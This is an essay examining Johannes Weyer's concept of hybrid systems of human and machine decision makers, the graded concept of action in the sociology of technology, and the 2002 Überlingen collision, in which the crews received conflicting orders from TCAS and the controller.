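# Johannes Weyer on hybrid systems and the cooperation of human actors with non-human agents

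## Who Johannes Weyer is and what he means by a hybrid system

Johannes Weyer is a German sociologist of technology. He studies what happens to decisions, roles and control when people run a system, such as an aircraft or a road network, together with machines that also make decisions. He calls this arrangement a hybrid system. He developed the idea from the mid-2000s on, and most of his examples come from traffic, such as driver assistants in cars, autopilots, and the collision-warning device in airliners.

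Weyer took his doctorate in Marburg in 1983 and qualified for a professorship in Bielefeld in 1991, according to the author's note in his *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit* (2017), a study of digital technology and public safety. In the 1990s he wrote about the automated cockpit of the Airbus A320. He held the chair in the sociology of technology at Dortmund from 2002 until he retired from active service in 2022, according to TU Dortmund's *Research area sociology of technology*. TU Dortmund now lists him as senior professor for sustainable mobility, and he takes part in projects that include trials of self-driving cabs. This account is based on texts other than his August 2006 working paper, *Die Kooperation menschlicher Akteure und nicht-menschlicher Agenten* ("The cooperation of human actors and non-human agents").

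### The technology of 2005

Weyer and Reineke's *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems* (2005) is an early statement of the idea. Weyer wrote the main text, and Simone Reineke added a case study of an air accident. Weyer started from what engineers then called pervasive or ubiquitous computing. The computer scientist Mark Weiser, who set out the vision in 1991, expected computers to disappear into ordinary objects until people thought about them as little as the electricity in the wall. Each object would have sensors to register changes in light, temperature, speed or distance, and would pass the data on. Weyer's illustration is a coffee machine that starts brewing a few minutes after its owner's first trip to the bathroom, bargains for coffee on the internet and downloads its own updates. He also used an example from Friedemann Mattern, another computer scientist, which raises the question of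 who has to pay if the machine orders expensive spring water from the Apennines because the local water is poor.

No single device of this kind is intelligent, and Weyer uses the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks to explain why this matters less than it might seem. Brooks first tried to build a robot that planned its way through a building. Its central processor needed a stored answer to every situation, it couldn't cope with ordinary changes in light and shadow, and a single step could take minutes to compute. The alternative was a multi-agent system, made of many simple and partly independent parts, each with its own rule. Under one such rule, if a sensor reports an object, the robot stops, turns by some number of degrees and carries on. No part has an overview, yet the robot gets through the building. Weyer concludes that the intelligence lies in the network and its coordination, and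 he measures it by the problems a system solves rather than by its likeness to human thought. He therefore had little patience with the debate about a superior race of robots. He thought large numbers of unintelligent but connected devices would change society well before any such race arrived.

Hybrid systems would first change the old understanding of technology, which Weyer calls instrumental because a person has a purpose and the device carries out the person's orders. He argues that this understanding fails once devices choose for themselves. People who act on a plan need a world steady enough that they can learn when the plan fails. A driver who finds that the pizza place sells no takeaways after seven will come earlier tomorrow. But if the electronic speed limit at the kindergarten was 40 km/h yesterday and a pizza offer appeared on the car's monitor, and today the car slows itself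 to 30 and no offer appears, the driver has no idea why and can only adapt. Weyer feared a reversal of roles, with technical agents behaving more and more like strategists and people like adaptive role players. The speed limit example is a little overdone, since drivers do get used to variable limits, but it shows that when a device stops being predictable, people lose the chance to learn from it as well as some convenience.

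### The definition and its borders

Weyer and Reineke write that a hybrid system "consists of human and non-human decision makers". Elsewhere in the text, Weyer adds that these decision makers are interrelated. He usually calls the human ones actors and the technical ones agents. A hybrid system therefore needs at least one person and one device that both make decisions, and the decisions of each must affect the other.

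Weyer's idea of a hybrid system depends on what counts as a decision by a device. The 2005 text does not define this separately, but in 2017 Weyer defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions independently, which includes departing from routines programmed by someone else. He concedes that no machine has this ability in full. A parcel drone cannot choose to become a hotel doorman, while a postman could easily change jobs. But Weyer still counts a device as deciding if, within the limits of its program, it can select among several courses of action according to what its sensors detect.

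A hammer is not a hybrid system under the definition, because only the person holding it decides. A fully automatic machine is not one either, at least while it runs, because no human decision is left in it. But whether a machine counts as fully automatic depends on where one draws the edge of the system. A driverless car is automatic when taken alone, but it forms a hybrid system with the pedestrians it meets at a crossing. Weyer (2022), in *Vermenschlichung der Technik?* ("Humanising technology?"), discusses the example of someone waiting at a zebra crossing. Today the driver and the pedestrian settle who goes first with a glance and a wave. Without a driver, the car has to recognise the pedestrian, work out whether she means to cross, and show her what it will do. Weyer reports that a situation of this kind forced the accompanying driver of an automated Mercedes to step in during a test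 drive in 2013.

Weyer's position is harder to distinguish from that of Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and a founder of actor-network theory. Latour described people and things as members of the same networks and held that both can act. In his view, a speed bump is an actor because it slows a driver much as a police officer would. In 2005 Weyer dismissed the theory in a footnote as long refuted. He also objected that Latour had never dealt with smart objects, only with things like key tags and speed bumps, which the instrumental view explains easily. The objection seems fair, because a speed bump does the same to every car and whoever put it there made all the decisions, whereas a brake assistant brakes or doesn't depending on what is in the road. By 2017 Weyer had moved much closer to Latour. He took the demand to treat humans and non-humans as equal players as the starting point for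 his own models, and said that a theory of how the two interact was still missing.

### The car that brakes for a child

In Weyer's best-known illustration, a child runs into the road and the car stops. The driver may have braked, or the brake assistant may have, and often both acted together. An onlooker sees the same thing in each case. Weyer and Reineke hold that one can say only that the driver, assistant and other devices as a whole have made a decision. In *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme* ("Managing highly automated hybrid systems"), Weyer (2008) extended the point to a car that comes safely round an icy bend, a result he credits to the interplay of the driver and the stability control rather than to either alone. Untrained users may not know what share they had in the result, and even trained pilots are sometimes surprised.

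The example shows only that the two contributions look alike to an observer on the pavement who has nothing else to go on. It does not show that they are inseparable or of the same kind. Weyer himself later gave a way to tell them apart when he remarked in 2017 that an assistant brakes with full force, while human drivers usually brake far too timidly. A data log would be a better way, and in his own simulation experiments Weyer recorded the assistant's decisions and compared them with what the human participants believed had happened. Whether a device that produces the same effect as a person also *acts* is a separate question, which Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer answered by distinguishing three levels of action. The example does support a more modest and useful point, that in ordinary use people often do not know who did what and have to live and drive with that uncertainty.

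### Who does what: the automation scale

"Acting together" can mean many things, and in 2008 Weyer used a scale of automation to sort them. The scale splits a task into four stages. Monitoring means following the state of the system, generating means working out options, selecting means choosing one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. At each level a human (H), a computer (C) or both (H/C) take each stage. Weyer printed six of the ten levels:

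| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2 Action support | H/C | H | H | H/C |
| 5 Decision support | H/C | H/C | H | C |
| 6 Blended decision making | H/C | H/C | H/C | C |
| 8 Automated decision making | H/C | H/C | C | C |
| 10 Full automation | C | C | C | C |

At decision support (level five), the person and the computer both watch the system and develop options. The person chooses, and the computer carries out its proposal only once the person has confirmed it. At blended decision making (level six), the computer carries out its proposal unless the person vetoes it. Only one cell in the table changes between these levels, but it means that when a distracted operator does nothing, the action goes ahead instead of being blocked. At full automation, the computer performs all four stages and, in the wording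 of Weyer's chart, ignores the human.

The scale fits the definition only roughly. Weyer presents decision support, level five, as a case of distributed action, yet the scale lists only the human (H) as selecting an option at that level. If deciding means choosing, the computer is an adviser and the system has one decision maker. Weyer can reply that whoever draws up the options helps determine the outcome, and in the same text he defines deciding broadly as planning, carrying out and evaluating actions. Level five then fits the definition, but "decision maker" becomes a looser term than it was in 2005.

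Weyer credits the scale to Klaus-Peter Timpe and colleagues at a Berlin centre for human-machine systems, citing a 2002 text by Timpe and Kolrep, but the scale is older. Its level names and every entry in the table match the taxonomy that the engineers Kaber and Endsley published in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) and presented again in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999). The remarks on veto and on ignoring the human closely follow a ten-level list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines, which Simpson quotes in *Command and Control Theory* (2021). Combining the two sources leaves an inconsistency at level two, where the table assigns generating options to the human alone but the remark beside it describes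 the computer offering a complete set of alternatives.

The engineers built their scale to keep operators involved, since people who only supervise a machine lose track of its state, trust it too much and forget how to take over. To test it, Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear moving boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at all ten levels of automation. The students cleared more boxes when the computer helped carry out actions, especially at levels two and three, where people still generated and selected the options. They cleared fewer when person and computer worked out strategies jointly. Whether the person, the computer or both selected the option made no significant difference. Ten-minute trials of a box game are weak evidence about airliners and no evidence about who should answer for a mistake. But the result counts against the expectation that handing the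 choice to the computer is the step that matters most for performance.

Later critics have questioned the scale itself. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan never meant his levels as a prescription for design, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such scales predict much about human performance in complex workplaces. These criticisms have little bearing on Weyer, who uses the levels for description, not design. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more serious objection that a single scale from manual to automatic wrongly implies that each gain for the computer is a loss for the person. He points to surgical robots, which are highly automated and give the surgeon finer control than before. He also rejects Weyer's idea that technology was becoming a "partner and co-decider".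 Computers, he writes, "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and designers who stop thinking of them that way will be clearer about who is responsible. The two are partly addressing different questions, since Weyer describes how people come to deal with such machines and Shneiderman recommends how to build them. But Shneiderman has the stronger argument about the scale, because one needs to know both how much a machine does and, separately, how far a person can still steer it.

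### A washing machine, a spam filter and a telephone call

An ordinary washing machine is not part of a hybrid system in the 2005 sense. It heats, turns and drains by itself, but its user picks the programme and the machine has no alternatives to choose from. In 2022, Weyer classed it among the automata that have taken over practical work. The "smart washing machine" he mentioned in 2005 would qualify if it chose, for example, its own programme or starting time.

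A spam filter passes more easily, and Weyer repeatedly uses it as an example of a device that decides. It sorts each message on its own, and the user can overrule it by retrieving a message from the spam folder. It sits near level eight on the scale, since it acts first and the user finds out by checking.

In 2022 Weyer gives the example of a phone call, which neither the telephone nor the human can make alone. He writes that sociologists of technology therefore speak of socio-technical, distributed or hybrid systems, and that people have lived in such systems since the beginning of civilisation. But a plain telephone makes no decisions, so under the 2005 definition the call has human decision makers at both ends and an instrument between them.

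Weyer's concept of a hybrid system has widened over time. In 2005 a hybrid system needed a technical decision maker. By 2017 Weyer was describing it as a system in which agency, the quality of being a bearer of action, is spread between people and technology to a varying degree. That definition sets no minimum for the technology's share, so even a telephone could qualify, and by 2022 any joint achievement of a person and a device was enough. The wider concept has some merit because it keeps sociologists from treating every new gadget as a break in history and turns their attention to how people and devices get things done together.

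In 2005 Weyer wrote of the threshold of a new era, and in 2008 he argued that technology was touching the human monopoly on decisions for the first time. If people have lived in hybrid systems since the first stone axe, as his 2022 text has it, the word "hybrid" can no longer mark that change. Weyer also loses his objection to Latour, because a driver and a speed bump together produce a slow car just as a caller and a telephone together produce a call. The 2022 text still separates automata, which carry out work, from autonomous or partly autonomous systems, which make decisions, but it no longer uses "hybrid" to express this distinction. The narrower meaning remains more useful for a case like the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, where a crew received opposite instructions from a person and a device, because it separates that device from the cockpit radios, whose role can be explained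 without a new concept.

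## Can machines act? The graded concept of action and Weyer's objections

Weyer took much of his vocabulary from a debate that the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer opened in 2002 with a volume called *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can machines act?"). In their own contribution, *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and action"), they argue against the view that humans act while machines only function. On this view, technology consists of objects that reliably repeat the same operations because they have to, while people choose, reflect and negotiate the rules they live by. Classical sociology made this distinction by definition, reserving the word "action" for behaviour that a conscious being intends.

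They dispute both halves of the sentence. People also function when they follow a routine or an official procedure, and much of what happens in society is unintended. Machines had begun to do more than function. The first industrial robots repeated fixed movements, while the next generation selected movements from a stored repertoire to suit the situation. By 2002, service robots were steering around people in busy rooms and finding their own charging stations, and a software agent could book a cheap trip and pay the bill without anyone prescribing the steps. In *Technik als verteilte Aktion* ("Technology as distributed action"), Rammert (2002) conceded that a new technology calls for a new theory only if it has properties that existing interpretations capture badly, but he thought the growing capacity of devices to act was such a property.

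The sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer complain that existing theories settle by definition whether machines can act. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, two critics of artificial intelligence, start from the premise that machines "can merely behave", and so could never find one that acts. Latour describes people and things in the same terms, which favors the opposite answer. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer instead follow Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether computers think with a test of whether a questioner can tell a computer's written answers from a person's. They ask when and how people ascribe actions to someone or something. Researchers can study this question, though a study of what people ascribe cannot by itself show whether they are right.

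### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer begin with a stream of activity instead of single actions. They argue that picking one act out of this stream and assigning it to one person is already an analysis, and that it leaves objects only the role of helping or hindering. They then draw on the social theorist Steve Fuller, who holds that agency shows up only against a background of things already going on, and that actors are "points of friction" that do not simply follow existing rules and structures. If so, people do not have agency from the start and in every situation, and to identify the actors, one has to look at who or what resists.

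Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use a holiday flight to illustrate what they call distributed action. If someone asks who flies the tourists to Tenerife, "the pilot", "the airline" and "the tour operator" are all correct answers, because the flight also depends on people who sell tickets, guide and maintain the aircraft, and rent slots at airports. In this sense, action is spread over many activities. But one can also answer that the plane flies the tourists, that the engines fly the plane, or that the autopilot flies it during the landing. Action is then also spread over human and technical contributors.

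Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer partly accept the sceptical objection that the last few answers exploit a quirk of grammar, which lets any noun be the subject of a verb. They write that such sentences make no sense taken singly, since no engine would fly anywhere alone or of its own accord. But an investigator can observe how the work is divided by establishing how far the pilot can still break off an automatic procedure, and how far a program can correct the pilot's mistake on its own. Accident investigators and courts already do this with flight recorders, and they draw much finer distinctions than the one between human error and technical failure.

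The point about observation is a good one, but the legal example shows less than it seems to. A court that traces a crash to faulty software will hold the manufacturer liable, not the software, even though the software helped cause the crash. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer hope to develop a view of distributed responsibility from distributed action, but that would take a further argument.

### From the cash machine to programs with beliefs

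If several contributors act together, one needs a way to say how much each of them is acting. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer propose a graded concept of action with three levels. Each level adds a condition to the one before, and there are degrees within each:

| Level | Condition | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Bringing about a change | A brief disturbance | A lasting reordering of what people do |
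| Contingency | Being able to act otherwise | Choosing between a few given options | Generating one's own options |
| Intentionality | Terms such as "belief" and "aim" serve to steer or interpret the behaviour | Someone ascribes a simple disposition | A complex set of such terms steers and coordinates the behaviour |

At the level of causality, it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine counts out the money. They differ in contingency, the ability to act otherwise. If the customer changes her mind and wants a smaller sum, all in small notes, she expects the clerk to manage that, whereas the cash machine carries on with its program.

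Contingency takes two forms. An actor can respond to new circumstances, unlike the ticket machine that rejected euros because nobody had converted it. It can also vary its own behaviour, so that others cannot easily predict it. Designers of computer games aim for this unpredictability, and according to Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, players of the shooting game Counter-Strike could hardly tell whether their opponents were programs or people.

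Intentionality is the contested level. If wanting requires a conscious subject, a chess program does not want to win, but one can interpret its moves as if it did. For some software, the language of wanting is more than a convenient description. Programmers build BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents from components that serve as beliefs, aims and commitments. Such an agent keeps an aim until it achieves it or finds it unattainable, and keeps a commitment until it fulfils it or the other party releases it. It can also report its aims to other agents or people and take theirs into account. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer even write that these agents really possess a capacity for intentional action, at least in the sense that they use such concepts to control their behaviour, and within narrow, largely predefined areas.

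Which level applies depends on the situation. If people care only that a human gets something done, they should not ask more of a machine before calling what it does action. That seems fair, but the borders between the levels are softer than the bank example suggests. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer place the if-else branches of ordinary software at the low end of contingency. A cash machine has many such branches, such as refusing a wrong PIN and paying out on a correct one, so by that standard it already chooses. Most of the useful information is then in the degree, meaning how many options a device has and who drew them up, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call their own remarks on degrees cursory.

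### Giddens, thermostats and the attribution of intentions

The levels come from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer acknowledge that they use his work against his intention. Giddens held that human actors make a difference to a course of events, could have acted differently at any phase, and can usually explain what they did when asked. He treated these three features as aspects of one concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into separate levels because they think that not every feature matters in every situation, and that Giddens got into difficulties over whether action must always be intentional.

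Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also loosen the last feature, Giddens's requirement that an actor be able to give an explanation. They require only that someone uses the vocabulary of intentions to steer the behaviour or to interpret it, and the interpreter may be somebody else. Even very simple machines can meet this condition. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1979 that one can consistently describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. Yoav Shoham, also a computer scientist, later remarked that nobody gains anything by doing so, because the mechanism is easy enough to understand without it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer can reply that the degree matters, since a thermostat's intentions exist only in other people's descriptions, while a BDI agent's aims help steer it.

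They accept attribution because people rely on it with each other. Nobody can see another person's intention, so people infer it from what the person says and does. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that motives are less a fixed element inside a person than the terms in which people interpret conduct and justify it to one another. The definition of who counts as an actor has also changed before. Lawmakers extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies, and German criminal law has recognised only since a reform in the 1970s that a mental illness without a physical cause can remove guilt. The definition might change again to include some machines.

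This does not mean that anyone can move the border at will. A researcher may know that scientific reputation is a motive with a particular history and still be certain that it is her own. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer warn that the debate risks becoming an academic glass bead game if it ignores such settled understandings.

Experiments that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass published in 1996 show that people attribute action to computers with little prompting. Participants found a computer more helpful when a symbol marked it as a member of their own team, although it behaved exactly like the other team's computer. They also criticised a computer less sharply when they had to give their verdict to the computer itself. Schulz-Schaeffer (2008), in *Deutung und Delegation* ("Interpretation and delegation"), adds a news report about an American who shot his laptop in anger. He argues that people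 who punish a computer treat it as the author of what it did, mostly without reflecting on it. These cases are good evidence that people attribute action to devices, but poor evidence that the attributions correspond to anything in the device, since the two team computers differed only in a symbol.

### Weyer's objections and the original text

In his part of the 2005 paper by Weyer and Reineke, Weyer praised the graded concept as the framework of a new and powerful paradigm for the study of technology. He illustrated it with a dishwasher, which he said does its job at least as well as a well-behaved husband. Deciding which dishes may go into it, however, takes a machine that can tell materials apart. He then raised several objections, some of which do not fit what Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote.

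According to Weyer, the model assumes that societies of technical agents work much like human societies, so that knowledge about one carries over to the other. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's original text gives little support for this reading. They write that machines of course do not act as people do, and that calling software agents "social" does not make their interaction identical to human interaction. They wanted a concept that lets researchers observe similarities without presupposing them.

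The objection fits Socionics better. In this German research programme, which Weyer names in a footnote to this point, sociologists and computer scientists modelled artificial societies together. Even there, researchers could test the assumption. Meister (2003), in *Agents enacting social roles*, describes the INKA project, whose agents coordinated by negotiating on the basis of practical roles. The researchers meant to bring these agents into human organisations and study the effects. When the INKA group later compared groups of people, groups of agents and mixed groups, the results differed widely, and the mixed groups did best.

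Weyer also objected that in this model people and machines meet on the same level, with no privileged position for either. But Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer leave open whether the relation between human and machine is symmetrical, and want empirical research to settle it case by case. A study might well find that the pilot holds every important option and the device none. The objection therefore misreads the text. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do insist on judging both sides by the same criteria, but the results can still differ. Weyer may have meant that people *ought* to have a privileged position, whatever the research finds. That would be a demand on the people who build such systems, and it belongs with his complaint about standards.

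Weyer objected that the model offers no way to tell desirable hybrid systems from undesirable ones. He found it too optimistic about risks and contrasted it with the view of the American researcher Gene Rochlin, who feared that networks of smart devices would end in total control. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do, however, close with practical questions that can be asked of any division of activities, namely how much spontaneous intervention it permits, how robust it is when something goes wrong, and how safe the system is. They also promise that attention to the agency of machines makes it easier to recognize the right balance between people and technology.

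But they never say what makes a balance right. A system might score well on safety because it permits no intervention, and the concept gives a designer no basis for choosing between the two. So the objection holds, though they did not set out to provide such a basis, and one can measure how much a device decides without knowing how much it should decide. Weyer did not supply the missing standard either. Weyer and Reineke name achievements worth protecting, among them data protection and the freedom to act on one's own intentions, but give no rule for weighing them against a gain in safety.

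Weyer's most damaging objection, made in a footnote, is that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, like Latour, have no detailed model of how people and machines interact. They call this interaction "interactivity" and sketch how a person and a BDI agent might coordinate by telling each other their aims, but their levels classify each party separately. Even if a pilot and a warning device both rank high on contingency, we can't infer which of them gives way when they disagree, whether the pilot trusts the device, or what either does differently after a bad experience. This is a large gap in a theory of action that people and machines carry out together. Weyer's related complaint, that the model still lacked empirical evidence, was fair in 2005 but does not count against the concept itself.

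### Would people and machines swap roles?

For Weyer and Reineke, acting strategically includes estimating what others will probably do and how likely a plan is to succeed. Sociologists used to attribute strategic action to people and adaptation to devices. Weyer feared a role reversal in which devices would act strategically and people would adapt.

The graded concept helps to state Weyer's conjecture more exactly than he did. One side of contingency is adaptation, the ability to respond to changed circumstances. A driver who follows a display's instruction to slow down still has this ability, but she may lose the other side, the ability to do something the system has not anticipated. A researcher could test the conjecture by recording which options the person and the device each have at a given moment, and whether the proportions shift as designers add more devices. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer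 include much the same question among the tasks for research, asking which activities widen or narrow a contributor's options.

The conjecture is weak in this form because it assumes that people used to be the strategists, and many never were. Bank clerks mostly follow a procedure, and assembly-line workers adapted to the conveyor belt long before it had sensors. Weyer offers the reversal as a possibility and gives no figures to show a trend. It is most plausible for pilots and drivers, who did have a wide range of choices and now share them with devices.

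### From definitions to experiments

In a later paper, Weyer (2006) moved away from the question of whether non-humans have agency, which he thought dominated the literature on autonomous technology. He asked instead whether smart technology breaks up an existing order, and how a new one comes about. To answer that, he needed an account of how people and devices respond to one another, which he had found lacking in the graded concept.

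Weyer and Robin Fink's *Autonome Technik als Herausforderung der soziologischen Handlungstheorie* (2011) ("Autonomous technology as a challenge to the sociological theory of action") combines a model of sociological explanation with experiments and computer simulation. The model comes from the German sociologist Hartmut Esser, who explains a social outcome in steps. He asks how people see their situation, which action they choose given what they expect and value, and how their choices add up. In *Die Interaktion von Mensch und autonomer Technik in soziologischer Perspektive* (2011) ("The interaction of humans and autonomous technology in sociological perspective"), Weyer and Fink discuss autonomous vehicles.

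Weyer's use of Esser is slightly surprising, because in 2005 he criticised this family of theories on the grounds that one can adjust a person's supposed expectations and preferences until almost any decision looks rational in hindsight. A simulation reduces that danger, since the programmer has to write the preferences down before running it.

Experiments also provide better evidence than anecdotes like the one about the laptop. With a log of the assistant's decisions, like the one Weyer kept in his simulation experiments, a researcher can count how often participants wrongly claim one of those decisions as their own. This separates attribution from behaviour, which the level of intentionality conflates, but it does not show whether the assistant intended anything.

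Adelt, Weyer and Fink, in *Steuerung komplexer Systeme* ("Governing complex systems"), later built a simulation framework called SUMO-S. It is based on Esser's model and on one by Clemens Kroneberg, in which people first decide what kind of situation they are in and then choose, either out of habit or after deliberation. The programmer has to specify who knows what and who reacts to whom, so the framework can fill the gap that Weyer had found in Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer. But if the same model of choice also describes the devices, it brings back the likeness between people and agents that Weyer had objected to.

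In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) develops the idea of distributed action differently. Sociologists treat a company as an actor although many people carry out its actions, and Rammert asks why a constellation of people and technical agents should not count as a particular kind of collective actor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company has rules about who may speak for it and who is liable for its debts, while a driver with a brake assistant has no such rules. An airline does have rules for its pilots and autopilots, but the airline is already the collective actor, so the new term adds little.

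By 2022 Weyer was writing about how people and artificial intelligence interact in everyday settings. His example of a pedestrian at a zebra crossing shows why studying this interaction can be more useful than asking whether machines think. The pedestrian can find out what a driverless car will do next without a theory of machine consciousness. She will probably still tell herself that the car wants to let her pass, which is the habit of attribution that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer described. Whether this habit helps her depends on how reliably the car then stops.

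## What is left for humans to decide: the Überlingen collision

Airline pilots also depend on a machine, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), when another aircraft comes too close. Weyer made TCAS his main test of what happens when people and devices share a decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen on Lake Constance, although both carried TCAS, and all 71 people on board died. Weyer concluded that the pilots still had to decide, and that automation had made the decision harder.

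### How TCAS works

Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by watching all the traffic in their area on radar and giving orders by radio. In the airspace Zurich controlled, aircraft at the same height normally had to stay at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart.

TCAS works from inside the aircraft and needs no controller. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, describes how it works. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their height. From the replies it computes where the other aircraft is, how fast it is approaching and the time until the two are closest, which engineers call tau. In the simplest case, tau is the distance divided by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic")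 when tau falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend. The crew should react at once and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If that is not enough, the unit can command a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

The trigger for a resolution advisory is a time, so the distance at which the advisory comes varies with the closing speed. Weyer described the trigger in 2005 as a distance of about six kilometres, but the aircraft at Überlingen approached each other at about 365 metres per second and were still some 13 kilometres apart when the advisories came.

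If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend. The controller has no part in this. In 2002 the advisories did not appear on his screen, so he learned of them only if a crew found time to report them. Weyer therefore treats TCAS as a multi-agent system, in which the aircraft's units determine the manoeuvre and the pilots carry it out.

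### The last minute

The Tupolev passenger jet was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The Boeing 757, a cargo aircraft with two pilots, was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet. The sequence below comes mainly from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), in which the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, combined flight recorder, radio and radar data. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

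| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:30 | Crew has been watching the Boeing on the TCAS display | Copilot leaves his seat for the lavatory | Occupied with a late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; captain complies | |
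| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the command to climb; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | | Reports a TCAS descent | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Weyer's 2005 account differs from this record on a point that matters for his argument. He wrote that TCAS had already generated its traffic and resolution advisories when the controller gave his warnings, but only the traffic advisory had come. The controller began his order seven seconds before TCAS issued the command to climb, so the Tupolev crew were already carrying out his order when the contradictory command arrived, rather than weighing two recommendations from the start. BFU assumes that they would have followed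 TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

Weyer also writes that the pilot flying the Tupolev insisted on obeying TCAS against the instructor, who was in command. According to the accident report, however, only a copilot in a rear seat, who had no duties on this flight, questioned the descent. The two men at the controls never discussed the contradiction. The flying pilot pulled back the control column at 21:35:02, perhaps in a moment of doubt, but pushed it forward again three seconds later, after the controller had begun repeating the order. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

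Reineke gets the sequence of events right in her annex to Weyer's paper, and correctly says that the copilot objected. But she places the controller's repeated order at 23:34:56 local time, seven seconds too early.

### Why both aircraft descended

Each crew could have followed either authority, which gives four combinations. The controller gave the Boeing no order, so obeying him meant staying level.

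| Tupolev crew obeys | Boeing crew obeys | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | Climbs | Descends | They separate |
| Controller | Controller | Descends | Stays level | They separate |
| Controller | TCAS | Descends | Descends | They collide |
| TCAS | Controller | Climbs | Stays level | They separate |

Obeying TCAS and obeying the controller are both safe rules if both crews follow the same one. The BFU confirms this for the controller's order, which came too late to keep the prescribed distance but would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If one crew obeys TCAS and the other obeys the controller, one combination fails, and the other would have worked only because the controller happened to send down the aircraft that TCAS would send up. To find the safe manoeuvre, a crew therefore needs to know not just which adviser is better informed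 but also which one the other crew will follow, much as a driver needs to know which side of the road everybody else drives on.

Weyer attributes the mixture to two safety cultures. American pilots learned to obey TCAS strictly, because it becomes active only when the controller has already missed something. Russian pilots gave the controller priority, because he could see the whole sky, while TCAS could not detect every aircraft and had no backup unit on board. This contrast is broadly right, but the documents were inconsistent. The Tupolev's operating manual ranked the controller's orders above TCAS but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. In the FAA's account, the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control in one passage and told pilots to follow TCAS even against the controller in another. No document told the Russian crew plainly what to do when the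 two commands conflicted, so they were not simply applying a clear Russian rule.

### The second-order decision

Weyer defined what is left for humans to decide most clearly in 2008. Pilots used to face a first-order decision about whether another aircraft was on a collision course. With TCAS, they face a second-order decision about which of two warning systems to trust and obey. He calls this the "re-entry" of the human decision maker. Automation takes over the choice of manoeuvre, but when something goes wrong, people come back into the process with more uncertainty and very little time. The Tupolev crew had about 35 seconds between the command to climb and the collision.

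All the pilots had completed TCAS training, but the Tupolev crew had never practised such an encounter because the simulators available to them had no TCAS. This supports Weyer's warning that automation deprives operators of the experience they need in an emergency, since pilots who rarely see a resolution advisory have few chances to learn how far to rely on one.

The idea of a re-entry fits the history less well. In the same 2008 text, Weyer writes that before TCAS, pilots had to follow the controller blindly because they had no instruments for forming their own picture of the traffic. So in controlled airspace, the controller had mostly chosen the manoeuvre. TCAS gave the pilot a second source of guidance rather than removing him from the decision and then bringing him back, and the difficulty arose because the two sources conflicted. Two controllers giving opposite orders would have created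 the same difficulty without any automation.

The Boeing's captain made no second-order decision. His training had settled the question in advance, and he disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the command to descend. So pilots with a smart device in the cockpit need not face the hard choice if somebody has already ranked the device and the controller and taught them the ranking.

TCAS also fits badly on the automation scale that Weyer printed in 2008. It generates and selects the manoeuvre, and the human carries it out. No level in his chart has this combination, because at every level where the computer selects an option, it also implements it. Weyer calls TCAS an assistant that helps the pilot choose. That description fits a crew free to disregard the device, but a pilot who follows the American rule carries out the device's choice. The German rules for the Boeing crew, which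 Reineke quotes, gave pilots slightly more discretion. A pilot who could see the other aircraft might judge evasive action unnecessary, but was never to manoeuvre against the advisory.

### Can automation remove human judgement?

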